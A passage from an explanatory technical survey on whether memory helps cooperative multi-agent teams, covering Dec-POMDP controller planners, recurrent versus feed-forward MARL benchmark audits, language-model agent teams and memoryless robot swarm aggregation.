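The can-collecting robots gain almost nothing from larger controllers. The nonlinear program and a search over deterministic controllers both reached values close to 32 with very small controllers, while bounded policy iteration levelled off at around 27. Pajarinen and Peltonen's *Periodic Finite State Controllers for Efficient POMDP and DEC-POMDP Planning* lists a value of 31.93 for a one-node Mealy controller, which is a reactive policy, and none of the larger controllers in its comparison beat that. Counting steps could help a robot guess its partner's battery level, but any gain is apparently too small for these planners to find.

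In the grid task, two robots on a two-by-two grid earn a point for each step they spend in the same square. They cannot see each other, and each senses only whether it is in the left or right half. Amato and colleagues' methods came close to their highest values within about a minute, and larger controllers added very little.

This curve flattened below the value that controllers can achieve. The nonlinear program reached only 5.66 with five Moore nodes, and Pajarinen and Peltonen later found controllers worth 6.89. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a central planner that received both robots' observations would earn 7.13, so the later controllers are within 4% of the highest possible value. A flat curve can therefore mean that the solver is missing better controllers.

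A case where memory can add very little is the broadcast task in the first version of the nonlinear program, by Amato and colleagues. Two agents share a channel that carries one message at a time, and each delivered message earns a point. Agent 1 has a message at the start and then has one on 90% of steps, while agent 2 has one on 10%. If agent 1 always sends and agent 2 never does, the team earns

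$$1+0.9\times\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=9.1.$$

The solver found this value with one, two, three and four nodes. The channel can deliver at most one message per step, so no team can earn more than $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and memory of any size could add at most 0.9.

### The tiger problem, where the search failed

The two-agent tiger problem has only two states, but it shows how badly a planner can underestimate the value of memory. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. On each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right one. As *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) explains, the tiger stays where it is as long as both agents listen. When either agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

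When both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. The standard rewards are:

| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

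A team that listens for ever loses 2 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth

$$\frac{-2}{1-0.9}=-20.$$

Bernstein and colleagues started with one node per agent that always opened the left door, which has a value of −150. They then ran their node-adding algorithm, with bounded updates in each round. After one round each agent had 3 nodes, after two rounds 15, and after three rounds 255. The value was −20 after each round. In the third round the computer ran out of resources during the bounded updates.

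More memory can help here, even though going from 3 to 255 nodes brought no improvement. A better controller is easy to construct by hand. In it, each agent listens twice. If it hears the tiger on the same side both times, it opens the other door on the third step. Otherwise, it listens again. After the third step, it starts over in either case.

An agent hears two correct sounds with probability $0.85^2=0.7225$, two wrong ones with probability $0.15^2=0.0225$, and one of each with probability 0.255. The third step then has these outcomes:

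| What the two agents heard | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both heard two correct sounds | 0.5220 | 20 |
| One heard two correct sounds, the other a mixture | 0.3685 | 9 |
| Both heard a mixture | 0.0650 | −2 |
| One heard two correct sounds, the other two wrong ones | 0.0325 | −100 |
| One heard two wrong sounds, the other a mixture | 0.0115 | −101 |
| Both heard two wrong sounds | 0.0005 | −50 |

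The expected reward on the third step is 9.191. Without discounting, the three steps together earn $-2-2+9.191=5.19$. This is the optimal value for a three-step game that *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives, so no plan does better over three steps. A team that repeats the plan for ever earns

$$\frac{-2-2(0.9)+9.191(0.9^2)}{1-0.9^3}\approx 13.45.$$

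The plan needs six Moore nodes per agent: one for the first step, two for listening again after a sound on the left or the right, one for listening after a mixture of the two, and two for opening the doors. A Mealy controller needs only four nodes for the same plan.

This equals the highest value in Pajarinen and Peltonen's comparison of planners. The table shows results from that comparison, Bernstein and colleagues' figure, and the controller above. For the periodic controllers, described below, the first number gives the number of nodes in each layer and the second gives the number of layers.

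| Method | Nodes per agent | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adding nodes, with bounded updates | 255 | −20 |
| Expectation maximisation | 6 | −16.30 |
| Nonlinear program, Mealy | 4 | −1.49 |
| Nonlinear program, Moore | 19 | −1.09 |
| Periodic, expectation maximisation | 7 × 10 | 9.42 |
| Periodic, deterministic | 10 × 30 | 13.45 |
| Three-step plan above | 6 | 13.45 |

Several planners had enough nodes to represent the three-step plan but still scored far below it. Expectation maximisation, with exactly the six nodes needed for the plan, averaged about 30 points less. Bernstein and colleagues also developed a heuristic version of their method. It produced controllers with six nodes per agent, but they noted that the solution was known to be suboptimal.

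Controllers with three nodes per agent can do better than −20. Suppose agent 1 opens the right door after hearing the tiger on the left twice in a row, and agent 2 opens the left door after hearing it on the right twice in a row. Each agent needs one node to wait for the first such sound, one to wait for the second and one to open its door. Solving the value equations for these controllers gives a value of about −14.1.

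Giving memory to only one agent also helps here, unlike in the cue problem, where both agents must be right. If one agent follows the three-step plan while its partner always listens, the team's value is about −2.9. Giving the partner the same memory raises the value by another 16 points.

### Why bounded updates keep listening

Suppose every node of both agents listens, and the linear program considers opening doors in one of them. Let $p$ be the new probability of opening the left door and $r$ that of opening the right. Opening the treasure door while the partner listens earns 11 points more than listening, and opening the tiger's door earns 99 points less. The future is worth the same either way, because all nodes listen from then on. The change in value is therefore

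$$11r-99p\ \text{ if the tiger is on the left,}\qquad 11p-99r\ \text{ if it is on the right.}$$

The two changes add up to $-88(p+r)$, so at least one of them is negative unless $p=r=0$. Bounded updates accept only changes that do not lower the value in either state, so the agents keep listening.

This happens even if the nodes already record useful information. For example, the six-node controller could have "listen" as the action in every node. In the node that an agent reaches after hearing the tiger on the left twice, the tiger is on the left 97% of the time. Opening the right door there earns 5.7 points on average, compared with −2 for listening. The nonlinear program can make this change because it counts only situations that arise from the actual start and weights them by their probability. Bounded policy iteration rejects it because the agent would lose 99 points in the rare case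 that the tiger is on the right.

More rounds of adding nodes would eventually solve the problem, but under Bernstein and colleagues' stopping rule, coming within 1 point of the best value would take 65 rounds. They completed three, and a fourth would have added $3\times255^2=195{,}075$ nodes to each agent's controller.

### When larger controllers do worse

Bernstein and colleagues also ran bounded updates on controllers of fixed size, starting from random deterministic ones. They did 20 runs for each size and recorded the best value. For small controllers, this value tended to rise with size. Very large controllers sometimes did worse than medium-sized ones, most clearly in the tiger problem and to some extent in the grid problem.

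Extra memory itself cannot cause this, since a large controller can always copy a small one. Bernstein and colleagues attributed it to the requirement that no update may reduce the value for any combination of world state and partner nodes. In the tiger problem, this creates 6 conditions if the partner has 3 nodes and 510 if it has 255, so large controllers get stuck more easily.

The averages reported by Amato and colleagues show the same irregularity. In box pushing, the average for bounded policy iteration dropped from 9.4 with three nodes to 7.9 with four. The nonlinear program's averages were more regular, but still somewhat uneven in the tiger problem, where a single run in which the agents open the wrong door can pull down the average of ten runs.

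### What a shared random signal adds

Amato and colleagues repeated their experiments with a two-state correlation device. In box pushing it raised the nonlinear program's average by about 8 points with one or two nodes and by less than 5 with three:

| Nodes per agent | No device | With device | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 6.3 | 20 s | 21 s |
| 2 | 32.0 | 39.8 | 115 s | 314 s |
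| 3 | 46.3 | 50.8 | 683 s | 1,948 s |

Giving each agent a third node raised the value by 14 points, nearly twice as much as adding the device to two-node controllers, but took about twice as long to compute. A designer short of computing time might therefore prefer the device.

The device also improved the results in the grid and the tiger problem. For the can robots, it helped only when the actions were fixed. In box pushing with fixed actions, the device lowered the value by about 5 points with two nodes, raised it by 7 with four and made no difference with five. A team can always ignore the device's signal, so a lower value must mean that the solver didn't find the best solution.

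In the broadcast task, the nonlinear program reached 9.1 with or without the device, but the device raised bounded policy iteration's average from 4.1 to 7.7 with two nodes. The best team in that task needs no coordination beyond a fixed division of roles, so the device must have improved the search rather than provided coordination the agents needed. A gain from a shared signal, like a gain from extra nodes, therefore does not prove that the task requires it.

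### What later planners changed

Most later methods either give the controller a more useful form or search for it differently.

Mealy controllers make the nonlinear program larger, because each value also depends on the current observation. Amato and colleagues shrank it by leaving out combinations of state and observation that cannot occur, and actions that cannot be best after a given observation, such as moving forward when a robot faces a wall. Their solver could then handle four Mealy nodes in box pushing in about 13 minutes.

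Periodic controllers have a built-in clock. Pajarinen and Peltonen arranged the nodes in layers, with links only from each layer to the next and from the last back to the first. The time step determines the layer, so an agent with ten nodes in each of 30 layers has 300 nodes but can be in only ten of them at any moment. This makes long controllers much cheaper to optimise. The method has four stages:

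1. Plan backwards from a distant last step. For each node, the planner samples a likely distribution over world states and picks a good action and good links to the next layer.
2. Go through the layers again and improve each agent's nodes in turn, using the situations that the current controllers actually lead to. If two nodes in a layer turn out identical, redirect the links from one to the other and use the spare node for a different situation.
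3. Join the last layer to the first, so that the controller can run for ever.
4. Continue improving the closed loop.

Backward planning gives the search a good starting point, which the other methods lacked. In the tiger problem, it can first find a node that opens a door, then the listening that makes opening a door worthwhile. Thirty layers also fit exactly ten rounds of the three-step plan, which may have helped.

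Expectation maximisation treats planning as statistical inference. It rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so they behave like probabilities of success. One pass forward through time computes how often the team is in each combination of nodes and world state, and one pass backward computes how much reward follows. The method then increases the probability of choices that tend to precede reward. The value never falls from one round to the next. However, each round multiplies the old probabilities by new weights, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A deterministic controller therefore never changes, and Pajarinen and Peltonen had to add noise to their starting controllers before using this method.

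Its results varied widely. In a task with two wireless transmitters, it did best of all, reaching a value of −175 with three nodes per agent. A one-node Mealy controller scored −297 on that task, which suggests that memory helps a lot, though the solver may have missed better reactive policies. In box pushing, the same method reached only 43 with six nodes.

Another approach fixes one agent's controller while a single-agent planner looks for the other's best response, and the agents take turns until neither can improve. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) uses this method for tasks without a deadline. In the tiger problem, it would not get stuck with both agents always listening, because an agent whose partner only listens can raise the value from −20 to at least −2.9 by changing its own controller. It can still get stuck when both agents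 would have to change together to improve the value, so one version restarts from 100 random sets of controllers.

### Searching with upper bounds

A planner that produces only controllers doesn't show whether better ones exist. Some methods also compute an upper bound on the reward any team could earn. One such method searches for the best deterministic controllers of a given size by filling in their entries one at a time and discarding partial controllers whose upper bound is too low. It finds the optimum, but Amato and colleagues could run it only for controllers of up to three nodes on the can robots and the tiger problem, and one node on box pushing.

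*A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, 2024) developed this idea for tasks with a deadline. Earlier versions of the search fixed one agent's or all agents' actions for an entire time step at once, which creates an enormous number of alternatives. Koops's version fixes a single action of a single agent at each stage, so every partial policy has only a few continuations, but the search has many more stages.

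For long tasks, Koops combined two algorithms. One searches for good policies with a sliding-window memory and groups windows that call for the same behaviour. The other computes an upper bound by assuming that the agents periodically learn the true state, which can only help them. On several standard problems, the value of the policies found was close to the upper bound, so a longer memory could add no more than the small difference.

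The bounds for the tasks in this section are looser. Bernstein and colleagues calculated them as the value a central planner would achieve if it received all the agents' observations. The table compares these bounds with the best values in Pajarinen and Peltonen's comparison and with the values of reactive policies. The reactive values are for one-node Mealy controllers, except in the tiger problem, where the value is for always listening.

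| Task | Reactive policy | Best controllers | Nodes per agent | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can robots | 31.93 | 31.93 | 1 | – |
| Grid | 5.50 | 6.89 | 5 × 30 | 7.13 |
| Box pushing | 123.46 | 149.85 | 5 | 183.94 |
| Mars rovers | 18.92 | 24.13 | 10 × 30 | – |
| Tiger | −20 | 13.45 | 10 × 30 | 59.82 |

The five-node result in box pushing comes from a method that works only for tasks with a clear goal. The best general method reached a value of 148.65 with 15 nodes in each of 30 layers. Both results date from 2011, but the 2021 paper on best responses still counted both periodic methods among the state of the art.

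By these figures, controllers with memory earn about 21% more than reactive policies in box pushing, 25% more in the grid and 28% more for the rovers. The earlier Mealy results alone gave only 16%, 11% and 4%. The true benefit may be smaller than the new figures, because the one-node values are averages over ten runs and the best reactive policies could do better. The tasks also need less memory than the node counts imply. In the tiger problem, six nodes achieve as much as the periodic controller's 300.

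### Larger worlds, still with two agents

The largest of these tasks has 256 states. You et al. planned for much larger tasks by requiring actions and observations to be deterministic, so that the only uncertainty is about the initial state. In one of their tasks, two robots travel through a road network in which some roads may be blocked. A robot can see whether a road is open only when it reaches one end of it, but it can also infer this from its partner's movements, since a robot that turns back has probably met a blocked road.

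The planner first computes a controller for each agent, assuming that the others see the whole state. The agents then take turns computing best responses. Without randomness, each observation can only rule out possibilities, which makes the single-agent problems far easier. On the largest road network, with over 10 million states, the planner reached an average return of 873 in about 28 minutes, compared with 531 in over an hour for the best earlier planner. An exact search ran out of memory even on a ten-step task on the smallest network, which has about 2,600 states.

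These results show that planners can find useful controllers in large worlds, but do not measure the benefit of memory. The experiments by You and colleagues did not limit the number of nodes or include reactive policies in the comparison. Every test had two agents. The method also does not apply to the soccer game, because the game's simulator carries out moves in random order.

For all these planners, adding agents is harder than adding states. The nonlinear program needs a value for each combination of world state and nodes, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents. Box pushing with two agents and four nodes per agent requires $100\times4^2=1{,}600$ values. Ten agents would require about 105 million, even if the number of world states stayed at 100. Amato and colleagues also expected larger teams to have more local optima, which would make a poor result even harder to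 interpret.

Peshkin and colleagues' soccer game has 73,080 states, so with two four-node players the program would need about 1.2 million values. Amato and colleagues' solver reached its limit in box pushing with 1,600. These methods therefore cannot determine how well four-node controllers can play soccer. Curves of value against controller size from two-agent tasks also give no direct evidence on whether larger teams need more memory.

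## Benchmark tests of trained teams with and without memory

Planners need an exact model of the task, but neural networks can learn much larger tasks by trial and error. In a 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues compared teams with memory (recurrent networks) and without it (feed-forward networks) in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. The teams with memory did significantly better in 16 of them.

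### How the audit measured the use of memory

The scenarios came from five families of tasks:

- MPE (Multi-Particle Environments), in which agents move to landmarks on a plane (3 tasks);
- SMAX, a fast imitation of battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit (12 maps);
- MaBrax, in which several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body (5 robots);
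- Hanabi, in which two players see each other's cards but not their own (1 scenario);
- Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen (5 layouts in version 1 and 11 in version 2).

Tessera and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. Both are policy-gradient methods, like the one the soccer players used, but they also train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is used only during training. In IPPO each agent has an independent critic, while MAPPO uses a centralised critic that can draw on information from the whole team.

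The researchers trained every combination of algorithm and network type with 10 random seeds and tuned the learning settings for each scenario. They then paired each recurrent run with the feed-forward run that had the same algorithm and seed, and subtracted the feed-forward return from the recurrent one. A one-sided Wilcoxon test ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. A memory gap counted as significant if a result this favourable to memory would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

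A recurrent team might also do better for reasons unrelated to the past, for example because its networks have an extra layer. The audit therefore included a measure of how far actions depend on history beyond the current observation:

$$\frac{\mathbb{H}(A\mid O)-\mathbb{H}(A\mid O,M)}{\mathbb{H}(A\mid O)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $A$ is the agent's action, $O$ is its current observation and $M$ is its record of the past, which for a recurrent network is the internal vector. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the action remaining after the observation is known that the record removes.

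In the cue problem, an agent that always names the cue correctly has a score of 1 while it looks at the blank screen, because the screen gives no information about its answer and its memory determines the answer completely. But if both agents must be right and the partner has no memory, this dependence on history does not help the team.

With limited data, estimates of this score are above zero even when the past has no influence. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the score. They concluded that a team benefited from memory only if the gap was significant and the real score exceeded the average shuffled score.

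### Where memory raised the return

The gaps in the table are medians for each scenario. Their sizes are not comparable between benchmarks because the benchmarks score performance differently. The last column counts scenarios in which adding a teammate's history and current observation to an agent's own information improved predictions of that agent's action.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helped | Range of memory gaps | Teammate's information predicted actions |
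|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 2.50 to 14.84 | 3 |
| SMAX, fixed battles | 9 | 9 | 0.17 to 1.24 | 6 |
| SMAX, random battles | 3 | 3 | 0.21 to 0.46 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | −1,028 to 452 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | −220 to 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | −61 to 31 | 9 |

If memory never helped, 37 tests at the 5% level would still produce about two significant results on average. Chance cannot explain gains in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios, but it could explain the single gain in MaBrax, since five independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time.

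The history score exceeded its shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, and Tessera and colleagues concluded that agents often track past information that brings them no advantage. The feed-forward teams' scores are a reason to doubt the measure. A feed-forward network has no access to the past, so its true score is zero, but in Overcooked V1 these teams scored between 0.10 and 0.17, and they scored higher than the recurrent teams in four of the five layouts.

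This is probably because past observations resemble the current one, so an imperfect estimate can attribute information from the current observation to history. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, because it also breaks their link with the current observation. The result for all 37 scenarios is therefore weak evidence that agents used their past. The result also means that the second condition excluded no scenario, so the 16 positive verdicts depend entirely on the difference in return.

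Two more measures describe how the agents coordinated. In 24 scenarios, teammates' actions on the same step were linked in a way their current observations did not explain. In 30 scenarios, one agent's past helped predict another's next action.

Across 16 scenarios from MaBrax and Overcooked V2, a teammate's hidden information helped to predict actions in 14, but memory raised the return in only one. An agent can remember only what it has observed, so its memory cannot replace information that only its partner sees, unless the partner's behaviour reveals it.

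### Three tasks with different hidden information

All three MPE tasks showed a significant memory gap, but they hide different things from the agents.

| Task | What an agent cannot see | How it can find out | Memory gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | Its own goal | Its partner sees the goal and can send messages | 6.50 |
| Speaker–Listener | The listener cannot see the goal | A speaker that cannot move sends messages through a narrower channel | 14.84 |
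| Simple Spread | Which landmark each teammate will choose | It can watch the teammates move | 2.50 |

In Simple Spread, the agents must cover different landmarks without sending messages. An agent can tell where a teammate is heading from two successive positions but not from one, which probably explains at least part of the benefit of memory. The recurrent MAPPO agents also had their highest history scores in this task.

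The gains in the other two tasks are harder to explain. As Tessera and colleagues point out, an agent in Simple Reference can receive information about its goal on every step, so it has little need to remember earlier messages. The task's history score was only about 0.06 and fell during training. In Speaker–Listener the score was about 0.10, even though this task had the largest gap. If the speaker repeats its message on every step, the listener should have little to remember.

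One possible explanation is that the messages are unreliable, because these algorithms train stochastic policies. Suppose there are three goals, and in each message the speaker names the right one with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. A reactive listener that follows the latest message is right 80% of the time. A listener that remembers three independent messages and follows the most common one, choosing at random if all three differ, is right about 91% of the time. In that case memory would make up for randomness in the partner's behaviour, and most of the benefit would disappear if the speaker always sent the same message for the same goal.

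### What the null results mean

The five Overcooked V1 layouts are fully observable, so the agents do not need memory, by the proof for teams that see the whole state. The layouts therefore serve as a control for how recurrence affects training when it cannot improve the best policy. The median gaps were −220, −40, −36, 0 and 0. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its internal vector, so the negative gaps must come from worse training.

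This makes the results for Overcooked V2 difficult to interpret. Version 2 hides information from teammates by design, so memory could be useful, but the recurrent teams had lower median returns in nine of the 11 layouts. If recurrence made training harder there too, that difficulty could have cancelled out a real benefit from memory. The results show that these recurrent teams were no better in practice, but not that memory is useless for playing well.

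In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the gap was 0.28 points. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) also found almost no difference between the two kinds of network in an earlier case study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, and concluded that agents could solve the task without any history. In the audit, they instead attributed the result to the algorithms' failure to exploit recurrence.

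Another result from the audit supports the later, more cautious interpretation. The choice of algorithm changed the Hanabi score by 1.3 points, more than four times as much as memory did. So the learning method limited the performance of at least some teams, and a better method might also make better use of memory. Too little training is a less likely cause, because each team trained for 10 billion steps.

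The observations may also have reduced the need for memory. In the 2025 study, each player's observation included the entire discard pile, so players did not have to remember which cards had been discarded. Tessera and colleagues noted that a different observation could make memory necessary. The discard pile, like the rovers' record of sampled sites, includes information about past events in the current observation.

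A null result on MaBrax has a more convincing explanation. An agent observes the angles and velocities of its own joints and the neighbouring ones. In the 2025 study, Tessera and colleagues suggested that these observations are enough to determine the best force to apply, so past observations add little. This fits the earlier pole-balancing experiments, where agents needed memory because they could not observe speeds.

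Tessera and colleagues trained "blind" agents on MaBrax tasks, giving them no observations, not even the time step. On some robots, these agents still achieved substantial returns. A team that moves forward by repeating a fixed pattern has little use for observations or memory.

The MaBrax results also depend on how long training lasts. Feed-forward networks did better overall in the 2025 study, which trained for 10 million steps. In the audit, which trained for 100 million, recurrent teams had the higher median return on three of the five robots, although only one gain was significant. The two studies also used different learning settings, but the difference in results is consistent with earlier evidence that policies with memory learn more slowly.

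### StarCraft battles that a team can win without looking

Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, but some of these maps may require agents only to keep track of time, not to infer hidden facts from the past.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the benchmark that SMAX imitates. They trained open-loop policies, which receive only the time step and the agent's identity. In effect, these agents learn which action to take at each step without ever seeing an enemy or a teammate.

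An open-loop team can succeed if little varies between battles. If the starting state and the effects of actions are always the same, some fixed sequence of joint actions is optimal, and the team can replay it. Ellis and colleagues compared open-loop teams with ordinary teams that had the full observation history and the time step. On four maps, the open-loop teams trained with MAPPO did as well as the ordinary teams. On some others they did worse but still won many battles. Open-loop training failed to find a good policy on only four maps.

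In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict a trained team's estimates of its future reward from the time step alone, with every feature of the battle hidden. For most of the battle, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate. The agents could observe enemies and teammates, but these details had little effect on the estimates.

Five of the fixed maps in the audit have the same name as a map where the open-loop teams either matched the ordinary teams or failed completely. The table compares the two sets of results.

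| Map | Open-loop team in StarCraft | Memory gap in SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | As good as an ordinary team | 1.24 |
| 3s5z | As good as an ordinary team | 1.17 |
| 5m_vs_6m | No good policy found | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy found | 0.34 |
| 6h_vs_8z | No good policy found | 0.17 |

In SMAX, the gap between teams with and without memory is largest on two maps where an open-loop team did as well as an ordinary one in StarCraft. The gap is much smaller on the three maps where open-loop training failed.

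A recurrent network can count steps, which a feed-forward network cannot do unless its observation includes the time. Part of the gap between teams with and without memory on these maps may therefore come from keeping track of time rather than from inferring anything about hidden enemies. This explanation is based on comparing the two studies, and neither tested it.

Other explanations are possible. SMAX imitates StarCraft with a different simulator, so a sequence of actions that wins in one may fail in the other. The three maps with small gaps may also be too hard for either kind of team to do well, which would leave little room for a difference. Adding the time step to the feed-forward agents' observations would help decide between these explanations. If the gap then closed, the team would need only a clock, which is much easier to provide than a trained memory.

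Ellis and colleagues designed a new version of the benchmark that makes fixed sequences useless. Each battle has randomly chosen units and starting positions, so the agents do not know either in advance. Open-loop teams failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps.

The three random SMAX maps in the audit follow this design, and memory helped on all of them. Open-loop teams, which have only a clock, fail on these maps, so agents need to observe the battle. That makes it more plausible that agents remember something about the current battle, such as an enemy that has moved out of sight. However, the failure of open-loop teams does not show that agents need memory, because a reactive agent with a clock might still do as well as a recurrent one.

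### Teams that learn to ignore each other

The 2025 case study by Tessera and colleagues shows how a team can avoid using memory in a task designed to require reasoning about teammates. In their Prediction Game, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will do. An agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. All four share a reward for accurate predictions.

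Recurrent agents, feed-forward agents and blind versions of both were trained with IPPO, using 10 seeds. Two of the four trained agents were then replaced with partners that followed fixed rules, without further training. The table gives the average scores.

| Agents | With the partners they trained with | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
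| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind feed-forward agents have neither observations nor memory, yet they reached 93% of the recurrent agents' score. All the agents were learning together, so they could make themselves easy to predict. If an agent always takes the same action, for example, the others can learn what it will do without watching it. The agents' recorded choices showed that they had settled into patterns of this kind, which Tessera and colleagues call conventions.

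The conventions failed with unfamiliar partners. The recurrent agents' score fell by about half, and the 95% confidence intervals for all four kinds of agent overlapped, so memory gave no clear protection. The recurrent agents could have used their memory to work out what their new partners were doing, but their training had not rewarded them for learning to do this.

In the first column, the recurrent agents beat the feed-forward ones by 0.38 points, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. This would probably count as a benefit from memory in a test of the difference in return, even though a team with no memory and no observations came within 8% of the best score. A designer should therefore look at the size of a gap as well as its significance.

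Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two fixed partners. Each partner cycled through a sequence of actions, repeating each action for a set number of steps. It started each episode at a random point in the cycle, so the learners could not agree on a convention in advance. The recurrent agents now learned to predict their partners well. Feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed to predict the fixed partners at all. The learners' actions also depended far more on their observations and internal vectors than before.

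A partner with four actions and a cycle length of 3 might play

$$1,1,1,2,2,2,3,3,3,0,0,0,\dots$$

A reactive neighbour that has just seen a 2 cannot tell whether another 2 or a 3 comes next. If it always predicts a repeat, it is right on two steps out of three. An agent with memory can do better by counting. Under Tessera and colleagues' rule, this partner changes its action after every third step from the start of the episode, and the random start affects only which action comes first. If the cycle length stays the same between episodes, a three-node Mealy controller can predict every action after the first by counting steps in threes and reading the partner's last action from the current observation.

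With a second partner that changes every two steps, the agent would need six nodes, because the combined pattern of changes repeats every six steps. The task therefore requires memory, but a small clock is enough, and the agent does not need to remember what its partners did earlier in the episode.

The networks were the same kinds as before, so the difference came from the task. An experimenter who trained only the original team could have wrongly concluded that recurrent networks cannot learn to model their partners, when doing so had no benefit in that team's task.

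The same study gives another reason not to judge the value of memory by how much information it contains. Tessera and colleagues measured how much an agent's internal vector revealed about its actions, as a share of the possible maximum. The figure was about 33% in the random SMAX battles and 32% in Hanabi, yet memory raised the return much more in SMAX and made almost no difference in Hanabi. This older measure also counted information from the current observation, which the audit's history score was designed to exclude.

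### Teams of language models

Language-model agents usually store their memory as text, so an experimenter can remove it without retraining the model. The teams with and without memory then have the same network size and training, but the result still depends on how well the model uses the text.

In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents in a communication network. Each agent owns some software tools and can contact only its immediate neighbours. One agent receives a task that may require tools belonging to distant agents. An agent that gets a request can run one of its own tools, pass the request on or refuse it. No agent can see the whole network or a list of which agents own which tools.

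One version of the agents used only the current observation. Another also had a history of the current task, including the neighbours it had contacted and the results they had returned. Both used the language model Qwen3.8 27B.

| Agents | Tasks solved | Collaboration score | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 5.2% | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| With a history of the task | 5.0% | 30.3 | 36.1 |
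| Pass every request to all neighbours | 40.6% | 68.7 | 45.7 |

The history made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved. Agents that simply passed on every request solved eight times as many, so the tasks were not impossible. The other agents probably did poorly because they rarely searched far enough for the right tool. A record of earlier contacts can stop an agent from asking the same neighbour twice, but it does not show who owns a tool that nobody has found yet.

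Agents did much better when they exchanged information about routes with their neighbours before the test and stored it, solving 33.8% of the tasks. They also communicated more, so the improvement may not be due to memory alone. Still, the result suggests that the history failed because of what it contained, not because the model could not use stored text.

*DPBench* (2026) includes a smaller test in which five agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), compete for shared resources and act simultaneously. They can deadlock, with each waiting for something another holds. Without memory, 90% of 30 runs ended in deadlock. The rate was 85% of 20 runs when agents could see their last three observations and actions, and 90% when they could see their last five.

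With so few runs, the tests could have missed a moderate benefit from memory. The 95% confidence interval for three steps of memory runs from 64% to 95%. But memory may also be of little benefit here, because remembering similar experiences gives identical agents no reason to act differently from one another. To break the deadlock, some agents must wait while others go ahead, and they could arrange this more directly through fixed roles, random choices or messages.

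Memory was more useful in a longer game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival world where agents explore, trade, make tools and fight. By default, each agent sees its last eight observations and actions and can write notes on a private scratchpad. An episode can last thousands of steps, so an agent following a long plan soon needs information from before those eight steps. Memory helped when agents used it to maintain plans with several steps, though communication had a larger effect on coordination.

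## Robot swarms that work with little or no memory

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that usually all run the same controller. A larger swarm does not always need a controller with more memory. In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues describe a memoryless, reactive controller that gathered 1,000 simulated robots into one cluster, although they had designed it with only ten.

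### Gathering with a one-bit sensor

Each robot is a two-wheeled disc 7.4 cm wide. A sensor at the front detects whether another robot is in the line of sight, but not how far away it is. The robot uses a one-node Mealy controller with two entries, each a pair of wheel speeds. In the table, 1 means full speed forwards and −1 means full speed backwards.

| Sensor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Resulting movement |
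|---|---|---|---|
| No robot in sight | −0.7 | −1 | Backwards around a circle of radius 14.45 cm, about 8 seconds per lap |
| Robot in sight | 1 | −1 | Turns on the spot, about 1.3 seconds per turn |

Each of the four speeds has 21 settings, which gives 194,481 such controllers. Gauci and colleagues tested every one in 100 simulations with ten robots. Their search could not stop at a local optimum, unlike most of the planners and learning algorithms that other researchers have used for teams. They found that the obvious rule, driving straight towards any robot in sight, was not the best.

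To see why the winning controller gathers robots, suppose that one robot moves and another stands still. The moving robot circles backwards until its sensor points at the other robot. It then turns on the spot until it loses sight of the other robot, and starts a new circle from its new heading. The turn shifts the centre of the circle towards the stationary robot. If the distance from the centre to the stationary robot was $d$, the new distance is

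$$d'=\sqrt{d^2-4Rr},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the circle and $r$ the radius of the stationary robot. If $d$ starts at 50 cm, the first sighting reduces it to 47.8 cm. After at most ten sightings, or about 83 seconds, the circle is close enough for the robots to collide. A stationary round cluster has the same effect as one large robot. If it has twice the radius, each sighting reduces the squared distance by twice as much.

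Clusters also move towards each other. When a robot on the edge of a cluster sees nothing while turning, it often moves to another part of the edge, where it may see a different cluster. As many robots do this, the whole cluster drifts.

### How well the reactive swarm performs

In 100 simulations with 100 robots, the robots always formed a single cluster within 663 seconds. Gauci and colleagues then ran 100 simulations for each group size up to 1,000, and every run ended in one cluster. The average time grew roughly as $5.34\,n^{0.88}$ seconds for $n$ robots, so ten times as many robots took about 7.6 times as long.

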